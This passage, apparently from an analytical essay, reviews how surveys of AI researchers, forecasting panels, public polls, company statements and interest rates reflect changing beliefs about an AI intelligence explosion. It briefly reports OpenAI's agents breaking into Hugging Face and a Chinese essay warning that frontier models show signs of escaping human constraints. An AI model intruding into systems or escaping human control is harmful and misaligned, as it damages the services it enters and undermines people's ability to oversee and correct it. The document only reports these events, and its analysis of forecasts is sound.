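Forecasts for nearer and more specific achievements moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys covered the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year.

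Researchers brought the distant goal forward after ChatGPT's release, but most of their forecasts for specific tasks had slipped since 2016. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers now expected 15 later than they had then and only three earlier. Some slippage is unavoidable, because a task that people expected by 2020 and nobody had managed by 2022 has to move to a later date.

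The survey asked when machines would be able to replace workers in four occupations. Compared with 2016, researchers expected this to happen later for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but earlier for AI researchers. The change for AI researchers is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

Many respondents nevertheless thought their own kind of work would be among the last to be automated. When the 2023 survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by life, physical and social science (77). Anyone who believes this should expect AI to take over most other work before AI research. AI could then have already changed the economy a great deal by the time the research loop started, much as Christiano predicted.

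Grace led a fourth survey in 2024. Its results were still unpublished in October 2025, when she answered common doubts about the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts has since reported them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends "sooner than we thought". But even this survey was done before AI was writing more than a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

### Opinions about an explosion

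AI Impacts also asks what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrives. It has used the same three questions since 2016, and each respondent gets at most one of them. In 2023, between 281 and 299 people answered each. Grace and colleagues give these medians:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the intelligence explosion argument to be broadly correct? | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
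| Will technology improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast, within 2 years? | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, within 30 years? | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 30 years? | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Only one of the five medians changed, and it changed before ChatGPT. The estimates may have been stable for even longer. Müller and Bostrom had earlier asked a similar question about AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, and their respondents' median was also 10% for the first two years. It was 75% for the first thirty years.

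A median can hide a lot of movement, particularly when people tend to answer in round numbers. We can check this for the first question because we know how many people chose each answer. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 9% of respondents called the argument quite likely to be correct, 20% likely, 24% about even, 24% unlikely and 23% quite unlikely. In total, 29% were on the likely side and 47% on the unlikely side, compared with 29% and 50% in the 2016 survey.

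With so few respondents, sampling error could hide a real change of seven or eight percentage points, but a large change would have shown up. Seven years of progress from AlphaGo to GPT-4 therefore changed researchers' views of the explosion argument very little in either direction.

Researchers could change their dates and keep their other answers without being inconsistent, because all three questions ask people to assume that AI has already reached a very high level. A chatbot that can write essays and computer programs is good evidence that this level is closer. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress would then accelerate, since we could expect to see such a chatbot whether r is 0.8 or 1.2.

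An earlier date for high-level machine intelligence still makes an early explosion more probable. Researchers' median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people within two years of that date. In 2022 they gave roughly a one-third chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2047, so the chance of both events was about 3%. In 2023 they gave a one-half chance, which raised the combined figure to about 5%. These figures are rough because they multiply answers from different people, but they show how someone can find a singularity in their lifetime more credible without changing their mind about takeoff.

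Grace and colleagues say the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. That is right for a fast explosion, but the median researcher also gave an 80% chance that technology would improve dramatically faster within three decades of high-level machine intelligence, and had done so since 2016. So most researchers who answered already expected a very large acceleration before any of the recent progress, but doubted that it would be quick.

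In the survey's wording, the explosion argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. A person can think this argument is right and still expect something to prevent the speed-up. A chart caption in the preprint describes the answers as forecasts that the speed-up will happen within five years, which is a stronger claim than the one respondents judged.

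The tenfold speed-up in the second question is in technology as a whole. Someone who expected AI software to improve ten times as fast while laboratories, factories and clinical trials held everything else back would have to give a low answer. None of the three questions isolates the pace of AI progress, which METR measured at Anthropic. The third comes closer, but under its wording vastly cheaper AI counts as vastly better, so a large fall in the price of running human-level AI might be enough.

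Two other questions help explain the doubts about a quick explosion. One asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. An intelligence explosion in software works by multiplying researchers' effort, which they considered less important. The answers varied widely, and suspiciously many people chose 0% or 100%, so I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking, but it fits the worry about a shortage of chips for experiments.

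The other question asked whether progress in the respondent's own field had been faster in the first or second half of their time there. In 2016, 67% said the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released. We should therefore be careful with reports that people in the field can feel the acceleration, since most of them could truthfully have said so in 2016, when AI wasn't doing the research.

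### How wording and sampling affect the dates

The AI Impacts surveys give very different dates for what looks like the same event. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, but in 2023 the date for tasks was 2047 and the date for occupations was 2116. That gap of 69 years was no wider than the gaps in the two earlier surveys.

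Grace and colleagues don't know why. They suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People who get the question about occupations first have to think about drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, and this may make the whole project seem harder.
- People may read "occupation" as including physical work, or may think about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore this.

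The way the question is asked also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents name the years by which they expect the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest are given a set of years and estimate the probability for each. In 2023, the first group's answers put the 50% date at 2040, and the second group's put it at 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight, and nobody knows which group's answers are better.

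Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that combining the answers takes several judgement calls. Each person gives only three points, and AI Impacts fits a curve through them and then averages everyone's curves. If somebody gives high-level machine intelligence a 5% chance in 10 years, 10% in 20 and 30% in 40, they haven't said when the chance reaches 50%. That date depends on the type of curve the analyst chose. This matters more for more distant dates, so the 2116 forecast deserves even less trust than the 2047 one.

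All this is a good reason not to rely on either year. The change between surveys is more reliable, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same and a constant bias would affect both surveys equally. Respondents gave earlier dates for both questions in 2023 than in 2022. Even those who gave probabilities for set years, whose dates were later, put high-level machine intelligence closer in 2023 than the combined forecast had in 2022. Researchers' expectations clearly moved, although we can't say precisely what the dates were before or after.

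Survey results can also change because different people answer. AI Impacts found working email addresses for 18,459 researchers in 2023, offered them $50 each and heard back from 15%. People who find the future of AI exciting may have been more willing to reply, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average researcher on the list.

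Respondents who did their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, so a survey with a much larger share of them would have given an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind. AI Impacts widened its survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but found that researchers from the new venues held much the same views as those from the original two.

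Sampling matters far more when a survey draws on a particular community. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, invited anyone interested to predict the year's AI progress. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, 17 years earlier than in the AI Impacts survey. Some of the difference comes from leaving out physical work, and some from two more years of progress. But people who volunteer for a forecasting exercise run by people known for short timelines aren't typical AI researchers.

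The same problem affects comparisons with a February 2026 survey of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 of whom let the organisers publish their answers. These leaders are well informed, but many chose their careers because they already thought advanced AI could come soon. We can use their answers to learn what that community believes, but not to measure how far the views of AI researchers in general have moved since 2023.

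### Asking the same people again

A panel avoids some of this trouble by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 and surveys its members every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists the panel's experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, who bring a record of good judgement rather than special knowledge of AI, and 1,400 members of the public.

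Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel again answered a question from its first survey about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans.

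Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, which is a noticeable but modest change over nine months. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% ended up within one point of their earlier forecast. The rest were almost evenly split, with 15% going up by more than a point and 11% going down by more than a point.

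The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed more than half of the gap between them. Their most common choice for the likeliest level rose from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century by 2026. This is better evidence than a similar shift among AI company staff would be, because superforecasters have less reason to talk up the technology. But they may have started too low and been catching up with the experts, or answering questions about AI every month may make panel members think more alike.

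Level 10 is the closest thing to a singularity on the scale. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching it by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. But none of these questions was about takeoff, and a higher expected level is compatible with both twenty years of steady progress, as Kurzweil would expect, and an explosion lasting a few months in 2035.

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence for the first time, so its answers can't show any change. It defined this as an AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human workers. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when was 2050.

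The experts gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree at all, with a median date of 2050 if it did, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050. They also gave a 75% chance by 2065 if the panel agrees, or about 60% overall, so the combined chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance of agreement and a median date of 2047.

These dates are later than the one from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, even though the definition is less demanding. That doesn't mean experts have become more sceptical since, because LEAP's members come from more professions and were predicting when most of a panel would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be some time after it did.

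### The "rapid progress" mistake

An earlier LEAP question also asked people to predict the panel's opinion, which caused confusion. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. According to the original report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not what the chance of rapid progress was. After a blogger called titotal and others pointed this out, the institute changed its report. The new wording, as quoted under the forum announcement *Introducing LEAP*, is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario.

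Two panelists with very different forecasts could both answer 23%. Alice is certain that progress will be moderate, but she expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Bob thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody would call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody would. We can't tell from the average answer how many panelists are like Alice and how many are like Bob.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario described AI with abilities close to AGI by some definitions, so people who expected much less still had to choose it as the nearest of the three. Someone who thought AI would stall in 2026 and someone who thought it would nearly match professionals by 2030 could give the same answer. The institute replied that "best matching" was meant to cover outcomes beyond both ends of the range, and that it hadn't designed the question to capture extreme possibilities.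 That is a fair defence, but it also means we can learn little from the 23% about a singularity, which is an extreme possibility.

### Forecasts about AI research

A LEAP survey in November and December 2025 came closer to the subject, as it was designed around the idea that AI could cause an explosion in its own capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports mostly indirect measures, such as programming scores, hiring and the value of AI companies.

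The median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee at the end of 2030 and $32 million at the end of 2040, up from about $14 million in 2025. That is growth of roughly 7% a year until 2030 and 5% a year after that. If AI took over the research and progress accelerated, we would expect value per employee to rise much faster, unless competition passed all the benefits on to customers. So the experts' median forecast doesn't include such an acceleration before 2040.

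The median expert also gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The experts expected the largest data centres to have about 2.6 times as much power capacity in 2030 as in 2024. They also expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it shortly after the survey closed.

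However, a central forecast is a poor measure of belief in an explosion, because a panelist who saw a 20% chance of one would still give the ordinary outcome as their central forecast. To learn what the panel thinks about extreme cases, we need its probabilities for them.

METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, if various hypothetical events happened first. This kind of question separates disagreement about when AI will be able to do research from disagreement about what follows. For example, two people with very different timelines might agree about takeoff. Eighteen participants are too few to generalize from, but the design is good, and repeating the study with the same people would show which of their beliefs had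 changed.

### Researchers inside and outside the companies

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about how soon it would happen and whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

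That split has at least two explanations. People at the companies see unreleased models and know how much their colleagues use them. They also work where belief in rapid progress is normal and helps to raise money, and anyone who expected the effort to fail would be less likely to take a job there. We can't tell which explanation matters more from interviews with 25 people who weren't chosen at random. METR's findings at Anthropic make the first explanation somewhat more plausible than it was in 2025.

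By July 2026, many more company employees were willing to express the concern publicly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories include Pachocki of OpenAI and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

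The number of signatures is impressive, but we don't know how many employees read the statement and declined to sign. Signing also doesn't require much confidence in an explosion. The statement calls the effect on progress hard to predict, and a researcher who gave a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years, the median answer in 2016, could sign without changing that figure. The starting point clearly seems nearer now, though. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and a 10% risk feels much more urgent when the event that triggers it may be a year or two away.

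AI researchers may have become much more cautious about the pace of development, but the surveys that suggest this asked about different things. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. The earlier question was about AI progress in general and the later one about frontier development, so some respondents could have favoured both faster progress overall and a slowdown in frontier development.

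Even a real swing wouldn't show that researchers now expect an intelligence explosion. They might want to slow down because they think one is likely, because they think one is unlikely but would be disastrous, or because they worry about something else, such as cyberattacks or job losses.

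## What do the public, governments and investors believe?

Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel barely changed their forecasts of AI's effect on society between 2025 and 2026. Larger polls show that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but hardly any include a question about an intelligence explosion. Pollsters ask whether people worry about AI or want companies to slow down, and less often whether machines will become smarter than people. Someone could answer yes to the first two questions because they expect to lose their job to AI that is no smarter than today's.

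Pollsters also rarely repeat a question in the same words, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out. One exception is a question that YouGov has put to about a thousand American adults twice a year since January 2021. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) lists the possible answers, which include that robots are already more intelligent than humans, that they will be in the future and that they never will be. Someone who expects this to happen in 2028 would choose the same answer as someone who expects it in 2300.

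### Does the public expect superhuman AI soon?

Americans were predicting early dates for advanced AI well before ChatGPT. A 2018 survey asked them about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, the definition used in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028. Two years earlier, AI researchers had given a 50% chance by 2061, though for a harder goal, machines that could do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers.

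The dates in Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* are even earlier. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The institute ran the survey in 2021, 2023 and 2024, so the two years are up or nearly up, but nobody can say whether the respondents were right because it didn't define any of the three terms.

Many of them probably weren't thinking of anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026), Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis report that 17% of a nationally representative sample in the 2024 survey believed sentient AI already existed, and another 38% weren't sure. They also put the same questions to people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Only 11% of that sample believed sentient AI existed, and the two samples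 differed significantly on 82% of the questions. So, as with the surveys of AI researchers, an apparent change between two polls may only reflect who answered.

People also give answers that are hard to reconcile. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports an October 2025 YouGov survey that asked 1,770 adults about several possible futures. In the survey, 61% said AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, but 63% said it would probably become so intellectually advanced that people couldn't control it. At least 24% must have called both likely. Both could be true, since people can lose control of things less intelligent than themselves. But many respondents may have been judging how plausible each statement sounded, without having a settled view of where AI is going.

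By July 2026, a fair number of Americans thought AI had already caught up with people in some ways. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports that 33% considered it better than people at complex reasoning and 28% considered it worse. YouGov also asked respondents to compare AI's thinking with that of 13 public figures and with their own. More people rated the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson above AI than below it, which was not true of any other public figure on the list or of the respondents themselves.

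A slight majority of respondents said in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is about as close as pollsters have come to asking whether recent progress surprised people. It doesn't show whether they expect the pace to increase further, since people can be surprised even by the steady exponential growth Kurzweil describes.

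### Worry has risen, but not steadily

Americans became much more concerned about AI around the time ChatGPT appeared. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. That share has stayed between 50% and 52% since, while AI went from writing passable essays to completing programming tasks that take a skilled person days.

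Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the result from late 2024.

| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned | Reported by |
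|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |

Concern fell by ten points while AI was improving quickly. If people were revising their fears mainly in response to what AI could do, we would expect concern to rise. The later samples had only about 1,100 people each, but their margin of error of around four points is too small to explain the whole fall.

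Politics seems to account for some of the more recent rise. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same progress in AI, but they may have followed different news about it, or liberals may have become more worried because a president they distrust opposes slowing it down. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious.

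In Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a former US Treasury official explains how self-improving AI suddenly became a mainstream subject that September. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Polls taken in the following days may reflect alarm at these warnings as much as considered opinion. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of such warnings, found that concern was rising in Britain too.

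At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That is higher than YouGov's figure even for liberals, probably because "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end". Respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%). The poll also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

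### Wanting AI to slow down

Many more people want AI development to slow down than clearly expect an intelligence explosion. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow, as Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers.

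Support for stopping AI altogether depends on the alternatives people are offered. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act by themselves to harm people, though they were hopeful about scientific advances. A year earlier, *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) had found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe, a policy its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many must have backed both.

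The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 adults, chosen to represent the country, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, summarizes the results:

- 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.
- 65% oppose a world without work, and 20% welcome one.
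- 58% say they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

The last figure is almost twice the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted to stop. The button question has no option for a slowdown, so people who would prefer one have to choose between stopping and carrying on.

Teslo uses these results to argue that even a safe version of the companies' future would be unpopular. That seems right, but a person can dislike the idea of a world run by superintelligence and still think it will never exist. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) finds that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, but this doesn't show whether they expect it to be built either.

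### Changing minds at a Harvard event

Most of these polls questioned different people each time. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned the same people before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed it with him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

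Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. They had to assume that AI companies could carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
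| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the median answer moved up only one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 would move someone from the first average to the second. Kestin and Soares report a much larger likelihood ratio, 3,734 to 1, but it measures how strongly the data show that the audience's answers went up, not how strong the case for AI risk is.

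People who choose to attend a talk with that title are unlikely to be typical. Before it began, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, though that question didn't mention unimpeded companies. Some may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing Soares, though their answers were anonymous. There was no comparison group. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer, which is too few to show that experts react differently.

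The event took about an hour, so the audience was responding to arguments, not to new progress in AI. Newcomers changed their views most, as we would expect if the arguments were new to them. News coverage of self-improving AI could have the same effect on a larger scale, and polls would then show a change of opinion that no new model had caused.

### What companies and governments say

Some AI company leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier* alongside their employees in July 2026, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement says only that there is a real risk of rapid acceleration, but some of the 76 people who added comments went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, which is very close to Good's idea. Zhao's view that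 companies were very close to AI that could beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence concerns only timing.

Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her, however often she updated her predictions. If the surprises were all in the same direction, her updates were probably too small. A forecaster who updates enough should find progress slower than expected about as often as faster than expected.

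In September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI took less than 24 hours to agree with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Martin. A company that wanted only to advertise its product would have less reason to ask for limits on it, so their agreement is some evidence that they take rapid self-improvement seriously. But calling on everyone to slow down is much easier than slowing down alone. Martin says the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each fears that its rivals would take advantage if it held back.

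The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay in November 2026 called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Party journals choose such warnings carefully, so the idea has become respectable in Beijing. The essay doesn't show how likely China's leaders think an explosion is, and a government that wanted more control over AI companies would have reason to publish it even if its leaders thought one unlikely.

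The American government now uses the word "superintelligence" far more than the Chinese government does, largely because an executive order on 29 September told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. A form about a customer service chatbot may now mention superintelligence. A count of the word in official documents would show a huge increase that autumn, even if nobody in the government expected machines to surpass people.

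President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders. This shows that he thinks AI matters a great deal, but not whether he expects an intelligence explosion or just sees AI as an important industry and a useful weapon.

### What interest rates might reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices may be better evidence of belief than polls or speeches. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that the price to watch is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know.) Their argument covers both the hopeful and the disastrous outcome:

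1. If people expect AI to make them much richer, an extra dollar will be worth less to them later than it is now. They will want to save less and borrow more.
2. If people expect AI to kill them, they also have little reason to save.
3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.

A standard formula in economics expresses this as:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

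The number θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain the economy was about to grow 20% a year, the rate would be 21%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish saw no sign of very high interest rates in long-term bonds, and concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within about 30 years. Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and the gains might go to companies whose shares investors can't yet buy.

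Interest rates are much better at ruling out a confident belief than at detecting a modest one. Suppose an explosion would make a bond's final payment worthless to its owner, who would by then be either fabulously rich or dead. A 10% chance of this before the bond matures makes it worth 10% less today. Spread over the life of the bond, this adds very little to the yearly rate:

| Chance of an explosion before the bond matures | Extra interest, 10-year bond | Extra interest, 30-year bond |
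|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points a year | 0.4 points a year |
| 50% | 7.2 points a year | 2.3 points a year |
| 90% | 26 points a year | 8 points a year |

These are upper limits, because the payment would still be worth something if people were only moderately richer. American ten-year inflation-protected bonds paid roughly 2% above inflation in 2025. That yield is hard to reconcile with investors thinking an explosion by 2035 was as likely as not, but they could easily have given it a 10% chance. The argument also applies only to an explosion that changes how people live, so, like Nordhaus's tests, it could miss one that stayed inside a few AI companies.

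*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines how US bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. The simplest interpretation is that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But prices respond to the difference between what happens and what investors expected, so an impressive model could lower yields if investors had hoped for an even better one. The study also covers only a limited number of releases.

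Other factors could also keep rates from rising much even if investors believe in an explosion. People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If most of the gains go to a few owners, everyone else has no future wealth to borrow against. An investor who is sure that markets are wrong can bet on higher rates, but the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. Yudkowsky had similar trouble finding a bet with Christiano.

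A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous evidence. According to Martin, forecasters expect American companies' spending on AI to reach as much as 2.5% of US output in 2027. Borrowing on that scale can push rates up even if every lender expects only ordinary growth. Government deficits and central bank policy also move long-term rates by a percentage point or more, as much as a 10% chance of an explosion within ten years would.

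Shares in AI companies fell in the week that Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown. Investors evidently thought that slower progress would mean lower profits, or that the warnings would bring tougher regulation. Either would hurt even a company that merely sold useful software. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than a trillion dollars each. An investor could justify such a price by expecting them to take over a large part of the world's office work, even if AI progress didn't accelerate.

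## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Many people who now expect advanced AI sooner say that their earlier forecasts were too slow. That is a good reason to change a forecast only if the errors mostly run in one direction, and the direction has depended on what people were predicting. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and the revenue of AI companies. Their forecasts of economic growth and jobs have been much more accurate. Several famous people in the industry have promised too much too soon.

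### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute spent four months collecting forecasts from 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Of these people, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in various fields (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They worked in teams, had incentives to be accurate and wrote out their reasons to persuade one another. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

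By autumn 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that forecasters had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
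| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so anyone who was wrong about that was likely to be wrong on all four. The combined evidence is therefore probably much closer in strength to the evidence from a single question.

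The experts' advantage also didn't extend to other technologies. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

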